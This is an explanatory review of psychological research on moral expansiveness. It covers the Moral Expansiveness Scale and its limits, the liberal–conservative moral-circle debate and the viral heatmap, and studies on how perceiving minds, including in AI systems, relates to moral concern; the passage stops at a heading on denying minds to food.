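# The psychology of moral expansiveness and the size of people's moral circles

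## What is moral expansiveness, and how is it measured?

Moral expansiveness is the range of beings and things to which a person extends moral concern, and how much concern each receives. Some people reserve serious concern for family and friends, while others extend a good deal to foreigners, prisoners, cows or coral reefs. Psychologists treat this as a trait that varies between people, and since 2016 they have had a standard questionnaire for it, the Moral Expansiveness Scale (MES). Researchers have since asked whether liberals have wider concern than conservatives, whether people care about whatever they think has a mind, and whether any of this predicts who will show moral concern for artificial intelligence.

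The older term, "moral circle", refers to the beings and things that a person considers worthy of moral concern. The philosopher Peter Singer made the image famous in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). He took it from the nineteenth-century historian W. E. H. Lecky, who described benevolence as extending first to the family, then to a class, a nation, a coalition of nations, all humanity and finally animals.

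Singer added an argument about why the circle grows. People who live in groups have to justify their conduct to one another, and "it benefits me" is no justification, because everyone else could say the same. So each person has to treat their own interests as one set among many. The same reasoning applies between groups. If a villager's interests count no more than a neighbour's, it is hard to see why their own village should count for more than the next one. Taken to its conclusion, the argument makes species as arbitrary a border as race. Singer stops at sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure or pain. On this view, nothing anyone does can matter to a tree, though felling one may still be wrong because of the animals that live in it or the people who enjoy it.

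The first psychologists to measure moral circles gave people a list and asked them to circle what they would include or cross out what they would exclude. The instructions affected the answers. *Toward a Psychology of Moral Expansiveness* (Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues, 2018) recounts that people who decide what to exclude have larger circles than people who decide what to include. People who had to name 3 members of their circle also reported larger circles than people who had to name 15, presumably because the harder task made suitable members seem scarce.

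An in-or-out answer also misses differences in degree. A man who thinks his daughter and a trout both deserve some moral consideration would give them the same mark, even if he thinks his daughter deserves far more. In *Moral expansiveness*, Crimston, Bain and colleagues (2016) built the MES to measure both breadth (how many kinds of entity get any concern) and depth (how much each one gets).

### The scale and its scoring

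People taking the MES place each of 30 entities in one of four zones, shown as concentric circles. Each zone has a definition and a point value.

| Zone | What it means to place an entity there | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Inner circle | Highest concern, with a moral obligation to ensure its welfare and a sense of personal responsibility for its treatment | 3 |
| Outer circle | Moderate concern, with much less obligation and responsibility | 2 |
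| Fringes of moral concern | Minimal concern, with no obligation or personal responsibility | 1 |
| Outside the moral boundary | No concern; feeling any would be extreme or nonsensical | 0 |

The points add up to a total MES score between 0 and 90. A person can put all 30 entities in the inner circle, because where they place one entity doesn't limit where they can place the others.

The entities fall into ten categories of three. The table lists them as worded in the US version and gives each category's average score in the first study, out of a possible 9.

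| Category | Entities | Average (0–9) |
|---|---|---|
| Family and friends | Family member, close friend, partner or spouse | 8.90 |
| Ingroup | American citizen, somebody from your neighborhood, co-worker | 6.40 |
| Revered people | US President, US soldier, charity worker | 5.39 |
| Stigmatized people | Homosexual, mentally challenged individual, refugee | 5.35 |
| Outgroup | Foreign citizen, member of opposing party, somebody with different religious beliefs | 4.52 |
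| High-sentience animals | Chimpanzee, dolphin, cow | 3.85 |
| Environment | Coral reef, old-growth forest, Grand Canyon National Park | 3.53 |
| Low-sentience animals | Chicken, fish, bee | 2.64 |
| Plants | Redwood tree, apple tree, rose bush | 2.52 |
| Villains | Murderer, terrorist, child molester | 1.10 |

None of the 30 entities is a machine, though some later versions include AI. Crimston and colleagues initially included a category of objects, such as rocks, but dropped it because most participants struggled to think about the moral standing of such objects.

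The list also departs from Singer's *The Expanding Circle* by including plants and landscapes. Someone who fully followed the book would put every human and animal in the inner circle and every plant and landscape outside the moral circle, scoring 72. To score 90, they would also have to feel personally responsible for the plants and landscapes, including a rose bush.

A drawback of adding all the ratings into one number is that people with very different moral circles can get the same score. Suppose Ana puts every human on the list except the villains in the inner circle, which makes 15 entities, and leaves the rest outside. She scores 15 × 3 = 45. Ben puts the same 15 humans in the outer circle and the other 15 entities on the fringes, so he scores (15 × 2) + (15 × 1) = 45. Carla puts her family and friends in the inner circle with every animal, plant and landscape, and leaves all other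 humans outside. She also has 15 entities at 3 points each, for a score of 45.

All three score almost exactly the American average. A researcher who saw only the totals could not tell that Ana cares only about people, that Ben cares mildly about everything, or that Carla would save the forest before the refugee. Rottman, Crimston and Syropoulos, one of whom helped design the scale, raise this concern in *Tree-Huggers Versus Human-Lovers*.

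### Consistency and the average ranking

For Study 1, Crimston and colleagues recruited 126 Americans through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon marketplace where people do small online tasks for pay, and analysed the answers of 117. The mean total score was 44.21. The scale had a high alpha of .92, on a range from 0 to 1, which means that people's answers to the different items were consistent with each other.

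Michael Aird goes a little too far when, in informal notes on the paper, he reads that figure as a sign that moral boundaries behave almost as if they had a single dimension, with people who include one sort of entity tending to include the others. A long questionnaire reaches a high alpha more easily than a short one, and not all the categories are closely related. A correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that shows how closely two measures rise and fall together. Concern for plants and concern for the environment correlated at .78, which is very close. Concern for the outgroup, such as foreigners, and concern for the environment, such as reefs, correlated at only .15, which is hard to tell from zero in a sample this small.

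Nearly everyone gave family and friends the highest score, while murderers, terrorists and child molesters ranked below plants on average. Sentience cannot explain this, since a murderer can plainly suffer and an apple tree presumably cannot. Crimston and colleagues leave open whether people believe that villains cannot feel or that they have forfeited moral concern by what they did.

The team excluded anyone who ranked villains above family or the ingroup, assuming they were not taking the task seriously. This rule lowers villains' ranking, but the effect cannot have been large, because it removed at most nine people. When the team later gave the full scale to a new sample and excluded only people who failed an attention check, villains again came last, well below plants.

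### What the scores predict

A questionnaire about concern is of limited use unless its scores relate to other things people think or do. In Study 2, Crimston and colleagues compared the MES with existing measures of morality in 119 Americans from Mechanical Turk. One measure drew on moral foundations theory, which sorts the considerations behind moral judgments into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. People with higher MES scores gave somewhat more weight to care (a correlation of .26) and less to loyalty (−.31), authority (−.27) and purity (−.24). The strongest link was with universalism (.36), a set of values such as equality and protecting the environment. Moral identity, the importance people attach to being a moral person, had no reliable link with the MES in this sample, though a modest one appeared in the next study.

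Participants then answered four sets of questions about making sacrifices to help others. In two, they weighed distant concerns against national ones, such as the habitats of great apes against a stable cost of living in America. In the third, they imagined an organ shortage and rated how likely they would be to give a kidney to each of seven people, from a charity worker to a convicted murderer. In the fourth, they imagined inheriting a large sum and rated how likely they would be to give some of it to animal and environmental charities. MES scores predicted answers to all four sets, with correlations between .25 and .44. They still did so in a regression that accounted for the older morality measures, explaining a further 8% of the variation in each of the first two sets, 4% for kidney donation and 3% for charitable giving.

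These are respectable results for a new scale, but some of the outcomes are ambiguous. As Aird points out, the charities mostly protect species and habitats, which is not the same as helping individual animals, and a person might want to save a forest only for the sake of humans who depend on the climate. The sample was also odd in that its mean MES score was 54.13, ten points above that of Study 1, although both groups came from the same marketplace and read the same instructions. A gap that large is a reason not to treat any one of these averages as the average for Americans.

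In Study 3, participants imagined a dictator who would wipe out a group unless a volunteer died in its place. They said how many members of the group would have to be at risk before they would give up their own life, with answers ranging from 1–10 members to all of them, or never. The eight groups were people from their hometown, people from Africa, people with an intellectual disability, prisoners, chimpanzees, ants, redwood trees and coral reefs.

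Among the 289 people analysed, the MES correlated at .25 with overall willingness to die. When Crimston and colleagues added seventeen other predictors, including empathy, identification with all humanity, connectedness to nature and belief in an afterlife, the MES still had a beta of .16. This means that a person one standard deviation (about 13 points) higher on the MES would be about a sixth of a standard deviation more willing to die than someone who matched them on the other predictors.

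That is a small effect, and adding the MES raised the explained variation by about 2 percentage points. Empathic concern and identification with all humanity each correlated slightly more strongly than the MES with overall willingness, at .28. But empathic concern predicted sacrifice only for humans and chimpanzees, not for ants, reefs or trees. The MES had some relation to sacrifice for every group on the list, though only a marginal one for ants. All of these sacrifices were hypothetical choices in an online survey, so participants gave up nothing by agreeing to them.

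### Is the prediction built in?

An obvious objection to these results is that the MES predicts sacrifice because willingness to sacrifice is part of what it measures. By definition, putting something in the inner circle means saying "you have a moral obligation to ensure their welfare" and feeling personally responsible for how others treat it. Someone who says this about chimpanzees, and a few minutes later says they would give something up for chimpanzees, may be repeating themselves.

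The overlap is deliberate. Crimston and colleagues argue that granting an entity moral standing means more when it comes with a commitment to act on it, and they wanted the scale to reflect what people would have to give up. They also saw the danger in this overlap, so from Study 4 onward they removed the word "sacrifice" from the instructions. In Study 5, they tested whether the MES only measured a general sense of responsibility. Participants completed the MES, a seven-item questionnaire on social responsibility and the dictator scenario, and rated how warm society considers each of the 30 entities. MES scores were only weakly related to social responsibility (.16, not statistically significant), and they still predicted willingness to die when responsibility and warmth were held constant (beta = .23).

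This answers part of the objection, because it counts against the idea that high scorers are just dutiful people who take responsibility for whatever comes along. But the finding is shaky. Study 5 had 87 usable participants, and the 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) ran from .003, which is practically zero, to .453. The responsibility questionnaire was also rather imprecise (its alpha was .67), so controlling for it would remove only part of what it was meant to measure.

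Controlling for general responsibility does not answer the more serious part of the objection, which is that people stated an obligation to particular entities and then, in the same sitting, stated a willingness to act on it. The zone definitions that the team published in 2018 still used the language of obligation. A better test would define the zones only by how much an entity's welfare matters, without mentioning what anyone owes it, and check whether the scores still predicted sacrifice.

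Study 6 went further by measuring what people did. First-year psychology students at an Australian university took the MES in a laboratory. The analysis included 89 of them, mostly women. They could then join a letter-writing campaign for Tommy, a chimpanzee for whom the Nonhuman Rights Project was seeking legal personhood. The experimenters warned them that success might have drawbacks for humans, such as disruption to animal farming. Joining meant staying longer to write some words of support, for no extra course credit.

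Each additional point on the MES raised the odds of joining by 6%, after controlling for the best predictors from the earlier studies. Because these increases compound, a student who scored one standard deviation higher (11.55 points) would have nearly double the odds. Again the estimate is imprecise, with an interval that begins at 1.00, the value for no effect. Joining was also a small act, and it took place in the laboratory straight after a questionnaire on which the students had rated a chimpanzee, so some may have joined to be consistent. The study shows that the scores can be associated with an actual choice and not only an imagined one, but it gives little idea of what high scorers do in everyday life.

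### The short form

Sorting 30 entities takes time, so in 2018 the same team published a ten-entity version, the MESx. In *Moral expansiveness short form*, Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues chose from each category the entity whose ratings best tracked the category as a whole. The ten are a family member, a citizen of one's own country, someone with different religious beliefs, a charity worker, a mentally challenged individual, a murderer, a dolphin, a fish, an old-growth forest and an apple tree. The team welcomed the omission of refugees and national leaders because opinions about them divide along political lines.

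Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency, was .94 for the full scale and .84 for the short form (the MESx), which is still good for ten items. In a sample of 518 Americans, half randomly assigned to each version, the two predicted much the same things. Willingness to die in the dictator scenario, for example, correlated at .27 with the short form and .24 with the full scale. However, five of the six correlations the team compared were weaker in the short form. None of those differences was statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the versions are equivalent, and the team advises against treating the MESx as a replacement for the full scale.

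The same paper reports two checks that nobody had yet run on any version of the scale. First, scores barely correlated (.09) with a measure of people's tendency to give answers that make them look good, which is reassuring. Second, when 307 people retook the MESx after five weeks, their two scores correlated at .61, so they only roughly kept their places relative to one another. That is more troubling for anyone who thinks of moral expansiveness as a fixed trait. Ten items may be too few for a reliable measurement, or people's circles may shift with context, as the experiments on including and excluding would suggest. The team favours context, but a single retest cannot show which explanation is right.

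### Other countries

Almost all the evidence so far comes from Americans paid to complete online tasks. Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues (2023), in *Moral expansiveness around the world*, gave the full MES to 6,665 people, mostly students, at universities across 36 countries. The mean was 45.93, close to the original American figure. Differences between countries accounted for only about 4% of the variation in scores, so nationality is a poor guide to the size of a student's moral circle.

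Kirkland and colleagues examined whether social conditions shrink people's moral concern. Within countries, people who trusted others more scored higher on moral expansiveness, and people who saw a wider gap between rich and poor scored lower. The effects were small. In the team's model, each one-unit increase in trust went with an increase of less than one point on the 90-point scale. Actual income inequality, measured by the Gini coefficient, was unrelated to the scores.

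The team proposes that a visible gap between rich and poor erodes trust, and that people who distrust strangers care less about them. This is plausible, but all the answers come from one survey at one time, and the team concedes that wide concern could instead make people more trusting. In the direct test, countries with higher average trust did not have reliably higher MES scores, although the paper's discussion describes the link with trust as holding between countries as well as within them.

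Kirkland and colleagues worked with totals, so their results cannot distinguish Ana from Carla. In *Cross-national insights into moral expansiveness*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025) instead compared how much moral worth each person gave to nature and to humans. They reanalysed student samples (7,443 people) and nationally representative samples from the World Values Survey and the European Social Survey (640,178 people). At least 25% valued nature over humans, and about 35% did the reverse, which leaves at most two-fifths with no preference. These preferences are too common to be limited to a few environmentalists, and the samples are too large and representative for them to be limited to students or Mechanical Turk workers.

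Law and colleagues found no consistent evidence that people have a limited stock of concern, so that caring about forests leaves less for foreigners. People who put nature first did hold stronger pro-environmental attitudes and, to a lesser extent, showed more bias against outgroups, but valuing nature was not generally associated with valuing humans less. Carla, who has no concern left for anyone outside her family, is probably an unusual case. A more typical nature-first person would care about foreigners about as much as other people do, and rather more about forests.

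## Do liberals have wider moral circles than conservatives?

When Crimston and colleagues first gave people the MES, they expected conservatives to score lower than liberals, because earlier research had linked conservatism with less regard for outgroups and less environmentalism. The 117 Americans in Study 1 rated how conservative they were on economic issues, such as welfare and taxes, and on social issues, such as immigration and abortion. Neither economic conservatism (a correlation of −.18) nor social conservatism (−.04) was significantly related to the total score.

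The team concluded that moral expansiveness is not just a matter of political attitudes. That conclusion is reasonable, but a sample of 117 could easily miss a modest difference. If the true correlation were .15, a study would need about 350 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

The claim that liberals have wider moral circles became well known mostly through a later paper, *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle*. In it, Waytz, Iyer and colleagues (2019) reported seven studies comparing what they call universalism and parochialism. Universalism means relatively more concern for distant, loosely bounded groups, and parochialism means relatively more concern for close, tightly bounded ones. They don't intend "parochial" as an insult. Because both terms are relative, one person can be more universalist than another by caring more about foreigners or by caring less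 about family.

### Family, nation and world

The first three studies used volunteers who had registered at the research website YourMorals.org. In Study 1a, 3,364 people rated statements about love for their family, their friends, their romantic partner and people in general. Conservatism correlated at .065 with love of family and −.065 with love of friends. Each correlation accounts for less than 0.5% of the variation, and Waytz and colleagues advise caution about correlations this small. They also concede that some liberals may think of friends as a closer circle than family, in which case loving friends more would not be universalist. Conservatism correlated more strongly with love for people in general, at −.20.

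Political differences were larger on questions about nations and humanity. In Study 1b, 13,156 people rated the importance of various values in their lives. Conservatism correlated at −.41 with universalism values, such as a world at peace, and at .46 with nationalism. These are large correlations for this kind of research, but nationalism was measured with a single item about protecting the nation from enemies. A high rating might reflect a view about defence more than special concern for compatriots.

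Study 1c avoids that problem because its 14,178 participants reported how much they identified with, and cared about, their local community, their country and all humanity. Conservatism correlated at .28 with identification with one's country, −.34 with identification with all humanity, and only .07 with identification with one's community. All three correlations remained after controlling for age, gender and education.

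The political gap is wide for the nation and for humanity, but close to nothing for family, friends and neighbours. Liberals report almost the same love of family as conservatives do, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they care about the world at their families' expense.

### Moving dots

Waytz and colleagues worried that people's answers about nations might only reflect their policy views, so they turned to material with no political content. In Study 2a, 4,428 people saw pairs of boxes, each containing six moving dots, and picked the box they liked better. The dots in a box either stayed locked in a triangle, moved individually but roughly kept that shape, or orbited one another freely. Conservatives had a weaker preference for the looser patterns than liberals did (−.20). A simpler version with 2,074 people gave a similar result (−.15).

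The team had designed both tasks to study how people feel about "superorganisms", groups that seem to act as one being. They had predicted that liberals would prefer the more disordered groups, and only later decided that the data also bore on moral circles. Liberals did prefer the looser groups, but a second prediction, that they would prefer dots of many colours, failed (−.01).

To test whether preferences about dots were related to concern for people, the researchers looked at 921 participants in Study 2a who had also taken one of the earlier studies. Dot preferences statistically accounted for a small part of the link between ideology and concern for looser social groups, although the confidence interval barely excluded zero. Perhaps a liking for loose patterns and a concern for strangers both come partly from temperament. But choosing a box of dots doesn't express moral concern, so these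 two studies are better evidence about a taste for order than about moral circles.

### A hundred moral units

Study 3a measured concern more directly. Waytz and colleagues asked 131 Americans from Mechanical Turk to divide 100 "moral units" among 16 categories, which ran from immediate family through friends, compatriots and all people to mammals, other animals, aliens, plants, rocks and "all things in existence". They described the units as a kind of currency for helping, giving and showing empathy, and told participants to treat the categories as non-overlapping, so units given to extended family did not also go to immediate family. Participants did the task twice, once to show how they divide their concern in daily life and once to show how people ideally should.

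Conservatism correlated at .32 with the amount participants said they personally gave to humans, and at .26 with the amount they thought ideal. Because the pool was fixed, the corresponding correlations for nonhumans were −.32 and −.26.

The team also scored the size of each person's circle. They multiplied the units in each category by its rank, from 1 for immediate family to 16 for all things in existence, and added up the results. Suppose Dan gives 60 units to his immediate family and 40 to people in his country, who rank seventh. His score is (60 × 1) + (40 × 7) = 340. If he moves the 40 units to mammals, which rank tenth, his score rises to (60 × 1) + (40 × 10) = 460, so his circle counts as larger even though his family still gets 60 units.

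Conservatism correlated at −.33 with this score, so liberals placed their units further out on average, but the correlation doesn't show which groups received fewer units as a result. A person who gives all 100 units to compatriots and none to family scores 700, as does a person who gives 60 to family and 40 to all things in existence.

The sample also included only 11 very liberal and 10 very conservative participants, according to the blog post *moral circles* (2024), which replots the original data and describes the trend in allocations as fairly weak. Some participants may also have misunderstood the categories. In ordinary English, "all things in existence" includes one's mother, so a participant who forgot the instruction about overlap could have put units there believing that this included her.

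A more basic problem is that a fixed pool forces trade-offs people may not feel. If a mother of three has to divide 100 points of love among her children, her eldest will get about 33, while an only child would get all 100 from his mother. This wouldn't mean that the mother of three loves her eldest a third as much.

Waytz and colleagues tried to address this problem in Study 3b by letting 263 people hand out as many units as they liked. Conservatism still correlated with the share going to humans, but at .14, less than half the earlier figure, though the drop is not quite large enough to rule out chance. A share is also still a relative measure. Someone who gives 900 units to humans and 900 to nonhumans has a human share of 50%, while someone who gives 9 and 1 has a share of 90%, but the first person may care about humans as much as the second, or more.

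The team found no ideological difference in the total number of units people gave (a correlation of .04), and concluded that liberals and conservatives differ in how they distribute concern, not in how much they have. This is the least convincing result in the paper. Participants' totals ranged from 10 to 10⁵³, so one or two enormous answers can determine the correlation. Consistent with this, the correlations for total concern, concern for humans and concern for nonhumans were all .04. Removing the most extreme participant did not change the pattern, but the next most extreme could then dominate in the same way. The units also had no defined value, so one person's million might mean no more than another's ten.

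### The heatmap

Without one figure, the paper would probably be little known outside psychology. The figure shows two sets of concentric rings with patches of colour, one set for liberals and one for conservatives. According to Know Your Meme's *Moral Circles Heatmap*, a history of the image's spread online, the hottest patch is around "all of your friends" for conservatives and around "all living things in the universe" for liberals.

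The image had circulated since 2021 and spread widely in 2024, when people such as the right-wing commentator Jack Posobiec posted it as evidence that liberals care more about those far away than those close to them. Big Think's *The story behind the internet's most viral (and misunderstood) political meme* recounts how people used it in early 2025 in the dispute over closing USAID, the American foreign aid agency. Dolan (2026), in *Viral heatmap meme gets it wrong*, reports that even the US Department of Homeland Security used it to make the same point. The chart suited an argument that was already under way. Axios' *Empathy is the new Christian battleground* (2025) describes conservatives, from evangelical pastors to Elon Musk, who have begun to treat empathy as a vulnerability on issues such as immigration.

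But the heatmap comes from a separate task in Study 3a, in which participants clicked on the ring that marked the extent of their moral circle. It does not show how anyone divided their 100 units. The instructions explained that each ring included all the rings inside it, so a person who clicked on "all mammals" also included family, friends and every other human being. A click near the edge therefore does not indicate that someone cares less for family. Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Concept Of Telescopic Altruism* calls the map a poorly designed attempt to show the limit of people's concern.

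The people who misread the heatmaps had some excuse. The paper's caption describes the maps as showing "highest moral allocation", as the memes do. The colours are also misleading, because the red at the top of the scale stands for 20 units on the liberal map and 12 on the conservative one.

The usual correction, that every click marked the outer limit of a person's moral concern, may also be slightly too simple. It implies that conservatives who clicked on their friends were unconcerned about wrongs done to most of their fellow citizens, which is hard to believe. Some of them probably clicked where their concern was strongest, regardless of the instructions, and some liberals may have done the same. The map would then mix outer limits with points of strongest concern, and nobody could use it to determine whether liberals neglect their families. Answering that question requires a task in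 which people rate family and strangers separately.

### Free rating and a fixed pool

Law, Bae, Young and Syropoulos (2026) ran that test in *Ideological differences in moral concern reflect circle expansion, not inversion*. (Young was also an author of the 2019 paper.) They used the MES, which is a free rating task, so giving foreigners a 3 doesn't limit the rating a participant can give family. The MES also defines what a 3 means, whereas Study 3b did not define its units.

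They began with a nationally representative sample of 1,000 American adults, who took a short version of the scale. They then reanalysed the answers of 3,201 people recruited through Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants, who had taken a longer version. Finally, they recruited 899 new people, with roughly equal numbers of liberals, moderates and conservatives. This group did both a free rating task and a fixed-pool task with 100 points. They preregistered this last study, recording their plans before collecting the data.

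In the free ratings, liberals, moderates and conservatives all gave the most concern to close others, by a wide margin in the online samples. People who gave more concern to human outgroups also tended to give more to their relatives. Liberals had larger circles overall because they gave more concern to distant targets, such as marginalised people and the environment, though conservatives gave slightly more to artificial intelligence.

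In the fixed-pool task, liberals gave more points than conservatives to plants and future generations, and slightly fewer to family and friends. Every ideological group still gave the most points to family and friends.

The political differences in concern for distant targets were small. Law told Dolan that they often accounted for 1% to 3% of the variation, which corresponds to correlations of about .10 to .17. At that size, a randomly chosen liberal would show more concern for a given distant target than a randomly chosen conservative roughly 56 to 60 times out of 100. The correlation of .14 in Waytz and colleagues' Study 3b falls within the .10 to .17 range, and the −.18 for economic conservatism in the first MES study falls just outside it. The first MES study therefore probably had too few people to detect a difference of about this size.

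The published abstract reports that close others came first across all studies and ideological groups, but very conservative participants in the representative sample showed no clear gap between their concern for close others and their concern for outgroups. They expressed somewhat less concern for their own relatives than other participants did, and no more concern for outgroups. An earlier version of the paper, *Dispelling the Myth of Moral Inversion*, featured this finding in its abstract. It did not recur in the preregistered study, and Law now treats it as a lead for future work.

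These results refute the claim that liberals typically put strangers first. They are weaker evidence that liberals care about their families exactly as much as conservatives do. Almost everyone gives family the top rating of 3 on the MES, so the scale would barely detect a small difference between the two groups. Some people may also give high ratings to whatever is on the list, which could explain the positive link between concern for outgroups and concern for relatives.

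The better task depends on the question. Free rating is better for finding out whether someone cares about foreigners at all, or has stopped caring about their children. A fixed pool is more like a budget, where money spent on one purpose is not available for another. The argument over USAID was partly about a budget, and there the conservative critics have some support, because liberals do send a somewhat larger share outward when they have to divide a limited amount. But the points in these tasks cost participants nothing. Nobody has yet checked whether liberals and conservatives would divide their own money the way they divided the points, and Law and his colleagues name tasks with real costs as a next step.

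### Causes and countries

All the studies measured ideology and moral concern at about the same time, so they can't establish which causes the other. Most of this research treats ideology as the cause only by convention. A student might move left because they came to care about refugees, or might pick up that concern from left-wing friends. Waytz and colleagues suspect that both politics and concern result from earlier differences in temperament.

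Economists have also treated universalism as part of what explains political views, rather than the reverse. *Moral Universalism and the Structure of Ideology* defines universalism as how far a person's altruism and trust stay constant as social distance increases, and measures it with choice tasks in representative surveys of 15,000 people across the Western world. Differences in universalism accounted for a substantial share of the differences in how much people wanted their governments to spend on things like welfare, foreign aid and the military. This suggests that the link is not confined to visitors to psychology websites, but it is still a correlation.

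Graham, Waytz and colleagues (2017), in *Centripetal and centrifugal forces in the moral circle*, argue that everyone feels both a pull towards their own group and a push against drawing lines between groups. Both appear early. Ten-month-olds prefer to take toys from someone who speaks their own language, yet one-year-olds will help a stranger even when they gain nothing by it. On this account, liberals and conservatives balance the same two forces slightly differently, which fits the small differences and large overlap between them in the free ratings.

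The samples in the 2019 paper were far from representative. Study 1a had 2,619 liberals and only 398 conservatives, and conservatives who volunteer for a website about morality may not be typical. The team also left out libertarians, who tend to score low on both universalism and group loyalty and so fit neither side of the theory. Waytz and colleagues checked their results against nationally representative American data from the World Values Survey, collected between 1994 and 2014, and found the same three differences. Conservatives leaned more than liberals towards family over friends, the nation over the world, and humans over nonhumans. The pattern is therefore older than the current polarisation, at least in the United States.

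Results from Canada, Australia and Western Europe resembled those from the United States, but results from Eastern Europe were mixed. Waytz and colleagues do not try to explain this, though they note that many Eastern European countries have a communist past and that words like "liberal" mean different things in different places. In a formerly communist country, a person who values order and tradition may well be on the left.

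They continue to predict that whichever ideology goes with a preference for order and closure will be the more parochial one. That could be right, but researchers would have to measure the preference for order separately, before looking at whom people care about. If they found a parochial left in some country and then decided that the left there must be the side that likes order, no result could count against the theory.

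## Does seeing a mind in something lead people to care about it?

Political ideology explains only a little of why some people have wider moral circles than others. Another explanation is that people care about whatever they think has a mind. Psychologists call attributing mental capacities to something "mind perception", and it doesn't have to be accurate. A driver who thinks his car is stubborn is perceiving a mind in it, and he may treat it as if it had one.

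### Agency and experience

Most research on the subject builds on an online survey that Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) reported in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*. Respondents read about 13 characters: a frog, a family dog, a chimpanzee, a fetus, a baby, a five-year-old girl, a man, a woman, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a dead woman, God, a sociable robot called Kismet, and the respondent. They then compared all 78 possible pairs on a single question, such as which character was more capable of feeling pain or which was better at planning. Eighteen versions of the survey covered mental capacities, and six covered personal judgments, such as which character the respondent liked more. The team analysed 2,399 completed surveys.

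The researchers averaged the ratings for each character and looked for capacities whose ratings rose and fell together across characters. Two dimensions accounted for almost all the variation. One, experience, is the capacity to feel, and includes hunger, fear, pain and pleasure. The other, agency, is the capacity to plan and act, and includes self-control, memory and telling right from wrong. Respondents rated God high in agency but low in experience.

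The two dimensions were linked to different moral judgments. Respondents thought characters with more agency deserved more punishment for causing a death (a correlation of .82, against .22 for experience), and they would find it more painful to harm characters with more experience (.85, against .26 for agency). Gray and colleagues relate this to an old philosophical distinction between moral agents, who can do wrong and bear responsibility for it, and moral patients, who can be wronged and are owed moral concern. On their account, people hold something responsible when they see agency in it and grant it rights when they see experience in it.

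The link between perceived experience and rights is partly interpretation. Respondents judged which character it would be more painful *for them* to harm, and a person can dread hurting a puppy without believing that puppies have rights. The correlations also rest on only 13 characters.

People also may not think of experience as one thing. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, found the same two dimensions when they repeated the 2007 survey's method. But when they asked each participant about 40 capacities of a single entity, such as a beetle or a robot, they found three groups: bodily capacities like hunger and pain, social and emotional ones like pride and guilt, and perceptual and cognitive ones like seeing and remembering. The 2007 survey counts both pain and pride as experience, so its results can't show which of them matters more for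 moral concern.

### Differences between entities and differences between people

The 2007 survey supports the claim that people care more about entities they see as able to feel. It does not show that people who see minds in more things have wider moral circles. Even if everyone thinks dogs feel more than bees and cares more about dogs, the people who credit bees with the richest inner lives might care no more about bees than anyone else does.

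The survey also found little sign that different kinds of people see minds differently. In the paper's *Supporting Online Material*, Gray and colleagues compared respondents by nine traits, including gender, politics, religion and dog ownership. Of 234 comparisons, 23 were statistically significant, while about 12 would be expected by chance alone. Republicans, for example, saw more agency than Democrats did in the fetus and in God, and less in the robot and the chimpanzee. Individuals within these groups may still vary a good deal, which the survey was not designed to measure.

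In Study 4 of their paper on the MES, Crimston and colleagues tested the claim about people. They recruited 96 Americans and analysed the answers of 91. Participants took the MES and rated how capable each of its 30 entities was of feeling fear and pain. Those who gave higher ratings overall had higher MES scores, with a correlation of .30. The link is real but modest, leaving about 91% of the variation in MES scores unexplained.

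Participants also said under what conditions they would die to save various groups from the dictator. This willingness correlated at .27 with MES scores but at only .06 with perceived experience. The MES still predicted willingness to die after the team controlled for perceived experience (beta = .24). So a wide moral circle seems to involve more than a belief that many things can suffer. But this evidence is weak. In a sample of 91, the gap between .27 and .06 could be due to chance, and the MES had an advantage because its zones already mention obligation.

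Even the correlation of .30 may partly reflect how people fill in questionnaires. Someone who tends to give high ratings will rate many entities as feeling and many as deserving concern. An earlier questionnaire, introduced by Waytz, Cacioppo and Epley in *Who Sees Human?* (2010), has a safeguard against this. It measures anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human qualities in nonhuman things, by asking people to rate from 0 to 10 how far animals, natural entities and machines have such things as consciousness, free will and emotions. *Exploring the relationship between anthropomorphism and theory-of-mind in brain and behaviour* explains that 15 further items ask about qualities that need no mind, such as how lethargic the average camera is, which helps identify people who give high ratings to everything.

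Waytz, Cacioppo and Epley found that these differences were stable, and that they predicted how much moral care and concern people gave to an agent. This supports the claim about people better than Study 4 does. But the questionnaire covers only nonhumans, so it can't explain why some people care more than others about refugees or prisoners. It also adds ratings of emotions to ratings of free will and intentions, so the total can't show which of these matters for moral concern.

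### Murderers and rivers

Murderers and terrorists come last in the average MES ranking, which suggests that seeing a mind in something is not enough to make people care about it. Another possibility is that people may see less mind in those who do harm. In three experiments by Swiderska and Kuester, participants attributed less mind to harmful robots than to benevolent ones. Crimston and colleagues asked people how much fear and pain a murderer can feel, but they reported only the average across all 30 entities, which doesn't show whether people saw less mind in murderers.

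Even so, a low opinion of murderers' minds can hardly be the main reason people care little about them, since people who want a murderer to suffer for his crime must think he can suffer. They more likely believe he lost his claim to concern by what he did. The two dimensions can describe his situation (he has the agency to deserve punishment and the experience to feel it), but they don't explain why deserving punishment should take away people's concern for him.

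People may also consider whether something means well when deciding how much to care about it. In Crimston and colleagues' Study 5, people who rated the 30 entities as warmer, meaning more sincere and friendly, also had higher MES scores. The correlation was .33, about as strong as the one for perceived experience. This is an awkward test because participants reported society's view rather than their own.

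An early experiment on AI gives clearer evidence. For *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (2024), Ladak, Harris and Anthis showed 1,163 Americans pairs of imaginary artificial beings that varied on 11 features, and asked which it would be more wrong to harm. Acting on moral judgments to a great extent, rather than not at all, raised a being's chance of being chosen by 24 percentage points. Expressing emotions raised it by 22 points, recognising emotions and cooperating with humans by 18 each, having a human-like body instead of none by 16, and autonomy by 11. The researchers suggest that people find AI threatening and so care about it most when it shows good intentions. That explanation would also fit people's low concern for murderers, who have shown bad intentions.

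Conversely, people care about rivers and forests, which have no obvious mind. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), Ladak, Wilks and colleagues asked 975 Americans about 14 AI systems and 12 other entities. Participants thought a river had almost no capacity for pain or pleasure, yet rated it high as a moral patient, well above every AI system.

One reply is that people care about the river for the sake of the fish in it and the towns that drink from it. The description they read mentioned fresh water and ecosystems. They were asked how wrong it would be to harm the river and how much moral concern it deserves, and neither question separates concern for the river itself from concern for the fish. The case counts against the idea that only minds attract concern, but it can't be decisive until people are asked about a river with no life in it and nobody downstream.

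### Denying minds to food

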